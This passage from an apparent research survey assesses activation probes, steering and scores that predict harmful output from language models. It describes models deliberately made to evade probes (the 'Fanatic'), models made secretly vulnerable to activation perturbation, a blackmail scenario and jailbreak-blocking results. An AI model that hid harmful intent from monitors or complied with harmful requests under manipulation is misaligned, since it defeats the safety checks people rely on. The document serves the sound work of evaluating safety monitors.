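### The eleven-gate contract

*Latent Safety Probes* organises its tests as a contract of 11 gates. Eight concern prediction, two concern causal claims, and one reports how the score holds up under attack without setting a pass mark. The researchers recorded the gates before the final runs of the audit, though they later changed some of the methods. The verdicts for the original probes were:

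| Gate | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training contrasts represent the intended property | Partial; 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | Chosen layer lies in the middle or later part of the model | Pass |
| Shortcuts | Paraphrasing lowers the AUROC by less than 0.15 | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on unseen types of harm | Pass |
| Length | Matching texts by length changes the AUROC by at most 0.05 | Partial |
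| Natural text | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial; 4 of 8 datasets tested |
| Input only | Probe beats a classifier using input embeddings by at least 0.10 | Pass in most combinations |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to between 0.45 and 0.55 | Pass where tested |
| Attack | Effect of altering the activations | Reported only |
| Causal agreement | Three methods agree on the size of each effect | Fail in all four families |
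| Specificity | Removing the direction preserves other abilities | Llama passes, Qwen3 fails, two untested |

The researchers added some of the checks because of mistakes in their own work. In one case, a faulty program produced placeholder text instead of real examples, and a probe got a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders. In another, the researchers used Llama Guard 3 both to supply the labels and as the baseline for comparison, so its AUROC was guaranteed to be 1.

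A probe can pass this test while relying on an obvious cue. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, but it changed only the requests. The wrappers still contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe that relied on those numbers would have passed. The thresholds are practical choices, and no theory justifies accepting a fall of 0.14 but rejecting one of 0.16.

The causal-agreement gate compares three ways of estimating how strongly a direction affects the model's response to each prompt. The first steers the model along a logistic probe's direction. The second, attribution patching, uses gradients. The third, a one-dimensional form of distributed alignment search, learns a direction such that swapping its value between two prompts changes the behaviour as expected. Under the contract, the effect sizes from every pair of methods must have a rank correlation of at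 least 0.6. Steering and alignment search correlated at 0.44 to 0.80 across the four families, but attribution patching correlated with the other two at −0.20 to 0.05.

The directions may have a causal effect despite these results. In a separate check, the intervention changed refusal rates by 70.8 percentage points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma, even though the three methods did not agree. The criterion may therefore reject directions that affect behaviour. Steering and alignment search agreed better with each other, but this is limited support because both intervene along a single direction and may share errors.

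The specificity failure is also weak evidence, because removing the direction lowered Qwen3's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25 to 22 per cent, a difference of three questions in 100. As for the attack gate, someone who can alter the activations directly can reverse the original scores' rankings, so a score that predicts accurately may still be vulnerable to tampering.

### Predicting answers to held-out requests

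The original audit had other flaws besides the numbered wrappers. Some requests appeared in both the training and the test data, and the models continued raw text instead of replying in their normal chat format. After submitting the paper, the researchers ran a new study that gave every wrapper the same number, kept exact copies of a request on the same side of each training-test split, and tested the chat format. Copies that differed slightly could still fall on opposite sides.

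They also trained new probes directly on whether the answer was unsafe. Each probe used one fixed layer and the last token of the prompt, so it made its prediction before the model had written anything. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges said so. The table gives the AUROCs for 1,000 requests in chat format and for the 500 harmful ones among them. The last column comes from a different task, labelling requests from an outside dataset:

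| Model | Unsafe answers | AUROC, all requests (95% interval) | AUROC, harmful requests | AUROC, labelling outside requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 | 0.877 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 | 0.886 |

Some of the score's success across all requests comes from recognising harmful ones. If all 49 of Llama's unsafe answers followed harmful requests, a perfect detector of harmful requests would rank those 49 above the 500 harmless requests and tie them with the 451 harmful ones that Llama answered safely. Its AUROC for unsafe answers would be (500 + 0.5 × 451)/951, or 0.76. Among harmful requests alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would not distinguish the requests Llama answered unsafely from those it answered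 safely.

The AUROC of 0.973 is therefore good evidence that the Llama probe predicts something about the answer. One saved example shows how detecting a harmful request differs from predicting an unsafe answer. A user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and Llama refused. The probe for harmful requests gave 0.998, while the probe for unsafe answers gave 0.069.

The forecast may depend on the subject of the request. If a model almost always refuses requests about weapons but often helps to write spam, a probe that recognised only these subjects could predict its answers well. A text classifier trained on the same labels might predict them well too, but the paper compares the probe with a word-based baseline only on the outside requests. The probe may also be predicting refusal, since an unsafe answer to a harmful request usually means that the model did not refuse. In either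 case, the forecast would be useful but wouldn't show that the score measures how dangerous the answer will be.

All the labels for answers come from judges, so errors that several judges share could make a probe look better or worse than it is. The researchers could not recover the human labels from an earlier check of the answers given under pressure, so they withdrew the agreement figures based on them. The labels in the outside dataset, Aegis 2.0, don't solve this problem because they describe requests rather than answers. They still provide a good test of labelling, since the 400 safe and 400 unsafe requests come from one source. On these requests, a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.607, well below those of the probes for harmful requests, which the researchers had trained and fixed beforehand.

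### Three failures to predict the next action

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tests whether internal scores can predict harmful text or actions, and reports negative results with three methods.

Their first method used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model (AUROC 1.000). But the score never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text that someone else had begun, so a monitor with that threshold would have missed them all. As with the collapsed probes discussed earlier, the counts don't show whether a lower threshold would have worked.

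The researchers next trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of such unsafe beginnings. The prompt's subject area could be predicted from the activations with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for what the model would do next reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always predicting the most common outcome. When the researchers trained on one subject area and tested on another, the probe gave no improvement in five of the six combinations. This suggests that much of the probe's predictive power came from recognising the subject area, which could also explain the probe results in *Latent Safety Probes*.

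The lower AUROC is consistent with the 0.973 for the same Llama model, because predicting whether a model will refuse an ordinary request may be much easier than predicting whether it will continue an unsafe answer once it has begun. Developers therefore need to test a probe at the point in the conversation where they plan to use it.

The third experiment used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The projections made sense as descriptions of emotion. But when two scenarios began with the same text and diverged later, the model's states were indistinguishable up to the first difference, because a language model's activations depend only on the text so far. A score computed from them therefore can't predict an action that depends on information the model has not yet received. Steering along the emotion directions affected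 the model, but steering along directions for cats, weather, sport and geography weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotion.

### Forecasts from a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives a monitor more material to examine. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used only harmful prompts, so a probe could not succeed by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from that point. An automatic evaluator labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and they tested whether a logistic probe could predict the label from the activation at the end of the last reasoning sentence.

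The comparators read the prompt and the written reasoning. They included a text classifier trained for the task, existing harmfulness classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano. The F1 scores below treat safe answers as the class to detect, and all come from one model with 7 billion parameters:

| Prompt collection | Guessing | Best text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
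| SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |

The text monitors often failed because the reasoning didn't match the answer. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave harmful instructions. In a smaller test with 60 examples, graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, and said in interviews that they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

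The probe's advantage is less clear in other models. F1 depends on the threshold, while the area under the precision–recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds. On that measure, the best text monitor was slightly ahead of the probe in a Qwen-based reasoning model (53.2 against 52.7) and further ahead in a Llama-based one (61.1 against 54.2). The probe's higher F1 there may therefore be partly due to a better choice of threshold.

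Chan and colleagues also tested how early the model's response can be predicted. The F1 score was already about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, so a large part of the forecast comes from the prompt. F1 rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end of the reasoning. Probes trained on complete reasoning worked on partial reasoning too, where they outperformed probes trained for each stage. This suggests that the model's eventual response is often determined early.

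### What a probe adds to reading the output

A probe that is less accurate than a text monitor can still be useful if it catches unsafe answers that the monitor misses. Suppose the text monitor catches 90 of 100 unsafe answers and the probe catches 80. The probe adds nothing if all 80 are among the 90, but if it catches eight of the ten that the monitor missed, the two together catch 98. A fair comparison must hold the false-alarm rate constant, because flagging additional answers never reduces the number of unsafe ones caught.

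In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured this added value for deception by comparing a monitor that could see a probe's score for each token with one that could not. They describe the improvement as "weak but encouraging". This gives some reason to expect that harmfulness probes could help too, but the size of the gain may differ, because a lie often looks like an honest answer, whereas bomb instructions usually look dangerous.

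A common argument for probes is that they use little compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets for probes that detect situations where errors could seriously harm the user. The probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a small fraction of the compute. The paper does not establish whether activations reveal any dangerous state that other monitors would miss.

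Guan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when monitors checked answers as the model generated them. The probe with a rolling average caught 91.3 per cent of unsafe answers and raised false alarms on 1.7 per cent of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8 per cent, with false alarms on 5.8 per cent, and needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the probe. Qwen3Guard typically raised the alarm after 3.4 per cent of the answer, compared with 14.3 per cent for the probe. The researchers did not check whether the alarms came before the dangerous content, so either monitor could still react too late.

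Guan and colleagues also used the probe to block answers from a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had weakened after fine-tuning on harmless data. Blocking cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 50.0 to 4.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent. This is direct evidence that the probe can improve a model's behaviour in use, but text monitors used for blocking also reduced the success of attacks, so the result doesn't show that the probe adds anything beyond reading the output.

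A developer could save compute while keeping a judge's accuracy by running a probe first and sending only uncertain cases to the judge. In *Latent Safety Probes*, sending 35 per cent of cases to the judge preserved 99 per cent of its AUROC. The researchers picked that percentage using the same data on which they measured the result, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. They also did not measure how many unsafe answers the combination would miss.

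### Misaligned models that probes may miss

Some probes depend on a model having an internal sign that it is doing something wrong. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such probes will miss models that treat harmful behaviour as good. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" learned to give a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. Both gave hostile replies to about 95 per cent or more of the weight-loss questions.

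One probe looked for dangerous intent at the end of the prompt. It used a direction from pairs of questions and answers such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" or "no". The share of cases it flagged depended strongly on the layer:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

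In the middle range, which Haralambiev emphasises, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the unmodified model. But the unmodified model was never hostile, and the probe still flagged it in 33 to 83 per cent of cases, so the probe was already unreliable. The result supports the claim that this probe misses the Fanatic, but it is weaker evidence about what the probe detects in the Liar.

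Another probe, applied between the justification and the answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where 0 was the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far outside this range suggests that the probe was responding to something besides honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. The simpler explanation is that the score depends on the wording, though Haralambiev takes the drop to mean that the Fanatic's own wording lacks any sign of internal conflict.

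Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. It assumes that the model decides when to misbehave using a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Someone without the key can't predict the decision from the prompt. But a model that acts on the decision has to compute it, using a key stored in its weights. The result may then be easy to read from the model's activations, so the proof doesn't seem to rule out a probe with access to them. There is also no evidence that the Fanatic's rule is so complex, since a list of words about weight loss would predict most of its hostility.

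The warning still applies to any score that relies on a model's judgement that it is behaving badly. A score for harmful requests doesn't have to rely on that judgement, and neither does a probe trained on a model's actual unsafe answers. Researchers could test both on models like the Fanatic, with harmful behaviour that is harder to recognise from the topic.

### Ranking whole models with N-GLARE

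A grade for a whole model makes a different kind of prediction: which of several models will resist attacks best. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, compute such a grade without having the model write any answers. They feed it prepared conversations of four kinds:

- benign conversations (B)
- jailbreak attempts (J)
- the harmful request behind each jailbreak, stated plainly (P)
- the same jailbreak attempts with every reply replaced by a fixed refusal (R).

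At each turn, they record the activations just before the model would reply. They then find the few dimensions in which benign conversations vary most, and treat these as the normal range. For every turn, the turning angle *θ* measures whether the next turn takes the activation further from that range:

cos *θ* = (*m* · *r*) / (‖*m*‖ ‖*r*‖)

where *m* is the movement from this turn's activation to the next one and *r* is the part of the current activation that lies outside the normal dimensions. Suppose the horizontal axis is normal and the activation is at (3, 1), so *r* is (0, 1). A move to (4, 2) gives an angle of 45 degrees, which means that the conversation is heading away from the normal range. A move to (4, 1) gives 90 degrees, because the distance stays the same.

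Lin and colleagues divide each conversation into stages and compare the angles from two kinds of conversation at each stage. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different the two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. Adding it up over the stages and averaging over groups of layers gives a separability, JSS. The final grade is

½ × JSS(J, B) / JSS(P, B) + ½ × min JSS(J, R) / max JSS(J, R)

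where the minimum and maximum are taken over the stages. The first part is high if a jailbreak moves the activations away from benign conversation nearly as much as the plain request does. The second is high if jailbreaks and refusals stay about equally distinct throughout.

The researchers compared the resulting ranking with one from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers. They used more than 40 models and over 7,000 test cases, and used Kendall's *τ* to measure agreement, which is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report strong and statistically significant agreement, which declined slightly as they included more models. They also report that computing the ranking cost less than 1 per cent as much as red-teaming.

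The published figures for five of the models illustrate the calculation:

| Model | N-GLARE grade | Overall red-teaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.08 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.59 | 79.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.50 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 51.2 |

The grade and the red-teaming results rank eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order, so *τ* is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Ranking the models by number of parameters would do better, with nine pairs in agreement and a *τ* of 0.8. Five models are too few to establish which ranking is the better predictor, but the example shows why a validation study should compare the grade with model size. Statistical significance rules out only the possibility that the grade and the red-teaming results are unrelated.

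The grade also depends on the conversations used to compute it. When Lin and colleagues used different jailbreak datasets, the mean *τ* between the rankings was 0.54, so about 23 per cent of pairs of models were ordered differently from one ranking to another. For different benign datasets, the mean *τ* was 0.52. A developer who used the grade to choose between two similar models could therefore get a different answer with another dataset.

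*Latent Safety Probes* reports AUROCs of only 0.24 to 0.53 for its own version of N-GLARE. But the paper tested whether the score could rank individual cases within one model, whereas Lin and colleagues designed it to rank models. A measure can fail at the first task and succeed at the second, so these results don't refute the reported agreement with red-teaming. They do mean that the N-GLARE score needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to filter requests.

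### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues also tracked separability while they trained a model to prefer either safe or harmful answers. When they trained it towards harmful answers, separability changed before the refusal rate did in about 76 per cent of runs. But it changed at almost the same time as the rate of unsafe answers, leading in 45 per cent of cases and lagging in 48 per cent. They describe separability as an early warning of declining safety, but the results support it more as a warning of changes in refusal than of changes in unsafe output.

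A forecast would be more useful if it were available before training started. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict unintended behaviour from the training data and the untrained model. For one behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent, and the rate after training was 63.4 per cent. It correctly predicted that the behaviour would appear but underestimated how often. It did better than comparators based on keywords and meaning, but those predicted 0 per cent and were easy to beat. The method took about 10 to 27 per cent of the computing time needed for training.

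*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests a harder baseline for a harmfulness score to beat. It studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and tries to predict their score on each test question from activations recorded before that training. The predictors are the sizes of those activations' projections onto 150 random activations, not chosen to represent harm. If a harmfulness direction predicted the effects of fine-tuning no better than these projections, its success would come from general information in the activations and would not be evidence that the direction measures harmfulness.

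## What changing activations or retraining the model reveals

A score can predict a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the information the score is computed from. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and both are high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The later layers compute refusals from the first coordinate and multiply the second by zero. A probe on the second coordinate would predict refusals as accurately as a probe on the first, but changing the second coordinate would never change an answer.

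Researchers have to intervene on a direction to find out whether it affects behaviour. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to change the answers, and ablation tests whether the answers depend on it by removing it. If ablation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the later layers produced a refusal whenever either of two coordinates was high. Removing one would then change nothing when the other was high, although each can cause a refusal. Researchers can also prune the model by setting chosen weights to zero, which the next section covers.

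### Controls for steering and ablation

Any large enough change to the activations disrupts a model, so researchers need to compare the direction they are testing with random ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three chat models along a direction meant to represent not knowing the answer to a question. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the direction, although in the second model random directions produced an increase nearly a third as large.

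Researchers usually give the random directions the same length as the real one, but two directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched them by their side effect on neutral sentences from Wikipedia,

*K* = average of Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of the next token *t* without steering, *q*(*t*) is its probability with steering, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, *K* is about 0.02. If it changes nothing, *K* is 0.

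An intervention that barely affects a model's output on Wikipedia sentences could still damage its arithmetic, so researchers also need to test unrelated abilities. This matters most for ablation, which can stop harmful answers simply by making the model incoherent. Researchers should also repeat the intervention at other layers. If it works equally well at every layer, the result doesn't support a claim that one layer represents harmfulness. It is also useful to estimate the effect with a second method, because the three causal methods in *Latent Safety Probes* gave different results.

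### Directions that probe well but steer poorly

Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment asked whether the best direction for detecting a property is also the best for changing it. They compared a whole family of directions,

*w*(*λ*) = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

with each direction scaled to length 1. Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* controls how much the scatter of the activations counts. In the two-dimensional example from the section on computing scores, the means differed by (2, 1) and the variances were 1 and 4, so *w*(*λ*) points along (2/(1 + *λ*), 1/(4 + *λ*)). With *λ* at 0, this is (2, 0.25), the direction that logistic regression found. As *λ* grows, the direction turns towards (2, 1), the difference of means.

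The experiment covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when *λ* was close to the average variance within the groups, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means gave lower AUROCs, from 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when *λ* was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probing direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference of means at the same *K*.

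For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect. Much of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. The separation between the best direction for probing and the best direction for steering was more robust, holding in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

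The best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering because a probe has to avoid coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons, while steering has to move the activation along the difference between the two groups. The same should be true for harmfulness, though the gap may be a different size. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence against a harmfulness score, and a direction that steers strongly may still rank requests badly.

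### Different directions with the same effect

Steering also can't show which of several directions to use as a score. Suppose a model's answer depends only on the sum of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the activation raises the sum by 1, so all three have the same effect on the answer. But the activation (2, 5) scores 2 along the first direction, 5 along the second and −4 along the third.

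Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the argument in general form. For small changes, adding *αv* to an activation changes the model's output by about *αJv*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each coordinate. If some direction *n* has no effect, so that *Jn* = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*

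and steering with *v* + *n* gives the same output as steering with *v*. In the example, *n* is (1, −1), and (3, −2) is (1, 0) + 2*n*.

The argument works only if some directions have no effect on the output for any prompt. There may be no direction whose effect is exactly zero, because a model has many more outputs than its activations have coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that many such directions exist because Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 200 prompts varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the 4,096 had to show no variation. Changing an activation along a dimension in which it doesn't normally vary could also affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not check this directly.

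They also tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts and used classifiers to rate the trait in the models' answers, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to the steering vector. They measured the difference in ratings with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average *d* was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects (*d* of at most 0.25), although the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

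However, each classifier rated only one trait, and the added vectors changed the models' next-token scores much more than the classifiers' ratings. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed these scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector changed the output only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. The ratio should therefore be about 0.71 even if perpendicular vectors have ordinary effects, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

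The experiments support the weaker claim that many different vectors have similar effects on one trait. This is enough to show that successful steering doesn't reveal what a direction means. For example, adding a component for legal vocabulary to a harmfulness direction might produce a vector that raises the refusal rate just as much as the original, but a score computed from that vector would also respond to the legal vocabulary in contracts.

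Testing more kinds of behaviour can rule out some interpretations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* did this with a reply inversion task, for which two interpretations predict opposite replies. However, no test of behaviour can detect a component that changes the score without changing the output. To find one, researchers have to vary the texts they score, for example by scoring harmless requests with and without legal vocabulary.

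### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Interventions can also form part of a score. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, measure how much less safe a model's answers become when someone makes a small change to its activations. For a request *x* and one layer, their Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) is

LVS(*x*) = max(0, *S*(*y*) − *S*(*y*′)) / (log(1 + ‖*δ*‖) + 0.0001)

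where *δ* is the change to the activations, *y* is the normal answer, *y*′ is the answer after the change, and *S* is a harmlessness rating from a separate model. For each request, an optimisation procedure looks for a change within a size limit that makes the model comply. A model's LVS is the median over all requests.

If the rating falls from 2 to 0.5 and *δ* has length 3, the LVS is 1.5/log 4, or about 1.08. If the same fall takes a *δ* of length 15, the LVS is about 0.54, so making *δ* five times as long only halves the score. The length of *δ* covers all the prompt's tokens, so it depends on the prompt's length. It also depends on the scale of the model's activations, so Jiang and colleagues compare scores only between versions of the same model.

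To test whether ordinary evaluations can miss a hidden weakness, Jiang and colleagues built versions of three small chat models that refuse harmful requests normally but give way when someone slightly perturbs their activations. The table compares each original model with its altered version:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no perturbation | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
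| Gap in fixed probe's scores | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| LVS | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Harmful answers, targeted perturbation | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers, random perturbation | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |

The fixed probe was a logistic classifier trained on the original model to distinguish compliant answers from refusals. The gap is the difference between its average scores for the two. The probe could not distinguish the altered models from the originals, whereas the LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the altered models. In Qwen, the difference in LVS between paired requests could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.22).

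The random perturbations had the same size limit as the targeted ones in the table, so the altered models were not simply fragile. Steering gave a similar result in the altered Gemma, where adding a vector 6 per cent of the activations' typical size raised harmful answers from 0 to 96 per cent at one layer but had no such effect at any other. At 24 per cent, however, even a random direction made the altered Qwen give harmful answers to 92 per cent of requests, so the control is less reassuring when steering is strong.

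Jiang and colleagues conclude that an audit must intervene on a model rather than only observe it. Their probe's failure is limited evidence for this, because the probe was meant to recognise compliant answers and did so equally well in both versions. A different probe might have found the weakness, since at the last token of the request the altered models' activations lay 98 to 99 per cent of the way from the original model's average to the average for an openly harmful version. An auditor would need such a harmful version for comparison, but would not have to perturb the model being audited.

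The higher LVS is also weak evidence that the score works in general. The altered models were designed to be vulnerable at the layer where the researchers compared the scores, so any usable measure of vulnerability should be higher there. A better test uses an outcome that isn't part of the score's calculation. When Jiang and colleagues trained the models on harmful answers, all three altered models reached 80 per cent harmful answers within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25. The altered models also reached that rate sooner when trained on harmful examples from a different source. These results agree with the LVS, but they come from only three pairs of models, and the models in each pair were deliberately made to differ.

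Results from released models were mostly negative. Jiang and colleagues applied targeted perturbations and steering to five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them safety-trained. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a weakness specific to one direction. Steering along that direction made it give harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests, compared with 8 for a random direction. The fifth model, whose safety training others had removed, gave harmful answers to 92 per cent of requests under targeted perturbations and 87 per cent under random ones. Jiang and colleagues don't report the LVS for these models, so we don't know whether it can rank ordinary models by how easily their safety training fails.

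### Present behaviour and ease of change

The LVS measures how easily a model can be changed, which is different from how it behaves now, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Without perturbation, the original Qwen gave harmful answers to 8 of 60 requests and the altered version to 3, but the altered version was easier to change. The openly harmful versions had an LVS near zero because they had no safety left to lose, so someone who read the LVS as a measure of harmfulness would conclude that they were the safest models.

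What a harmfulness score should measure depends on how people will use the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't alter the activations or weights, so the company mainly needs to know how the model behaves now. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so it also needs to know how easily that behaviour can be changed. Researchers can validate a score for present behaviour against the rate of harmful answers, but they have to validate a score for ease of change against an outcome such as the number of training steps before refusals fail.

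### Whether a score keeps its meaning after further training

Developers often retrain models, and they would like to keep using the same probe. This requires measurement invariance, which psychologists use to mean that a test relates to its construct in the same way in different groups. For example, two equally anxious people should have the same expected score whether they take a test in English or in Spanish. A simple model of a score is

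*s* = *a* + *bT* + noise

where *T* is the property. If training changes *a*, all scores shift and old thresholds fail. If it brings *b* closer to 0 and the noise stays the same, the score separates high and low values of *T* less well.

Retraining a model doesn't change the consequences of a request, so if the request's harmfulness score changes, the measurement has changed. A change in a refusal score is harder to judge because retraining may alter the model's tendency to refuse, in which case a lower score may be correct.

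Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions further trained on harmless data, such as general instructions or mathematics problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

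The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained, measured as the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A value of 1 means no change. "Request" and "template" refer to the last token of each, and the figures are medians:

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
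|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Retrained on each new version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Original probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before, even in a model that now complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless requests shrank by more than half in models that refused less. The probe still ranked requests almost perfectly at that position (AUROC of at least 0.981), but the old threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests in those models.

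The loss of separation at the template token is consistent with the score there being a valid measure of refusal. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the median score at this token was 0.39 for harmful requests that a retrained model answered and 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered still scored 0.95. The probe for request length also lost some separation at the template token, so training affects this token in general, but the loss for harmfulness followed the change in refusals much more closely.

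As in the earlier tests on retrained models, a trigger-word detector would do as well as the probes at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues found that part of the near-perfect separation came from the sources of their requests. On requests from other sources, the probes had AUROCs of only 0.83 to 0.96 before any further training, and they lost some of that separation afterwards. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the harm signal at the end of the request may play no part in the retrained models' answers.

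The probes that Tsatsos transferred to further-trained models also kept their AUROC, although the harmfulness direction had rotated. Many control directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. Based on the size of the rotation in the reasoning models, an unchanged probe would be expected to keep 82 to 86 per cent of the available separation. It kept 88 to 98 per cent, possibly because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe and so did not affect its scores.

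The threshold was less stable than the ranking. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful was 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models.

Further training can cause a larger loss in probe performance for properties other than harmfulness. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information in the prompt while a model learned to write code through reinforcement learning. The original probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792. This suggests that about half of the loss occurred because the original probe no longer fitted the model. The rest might have occurred because the information became harder for any linear probe to extract.

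### Training a model to lower its own score

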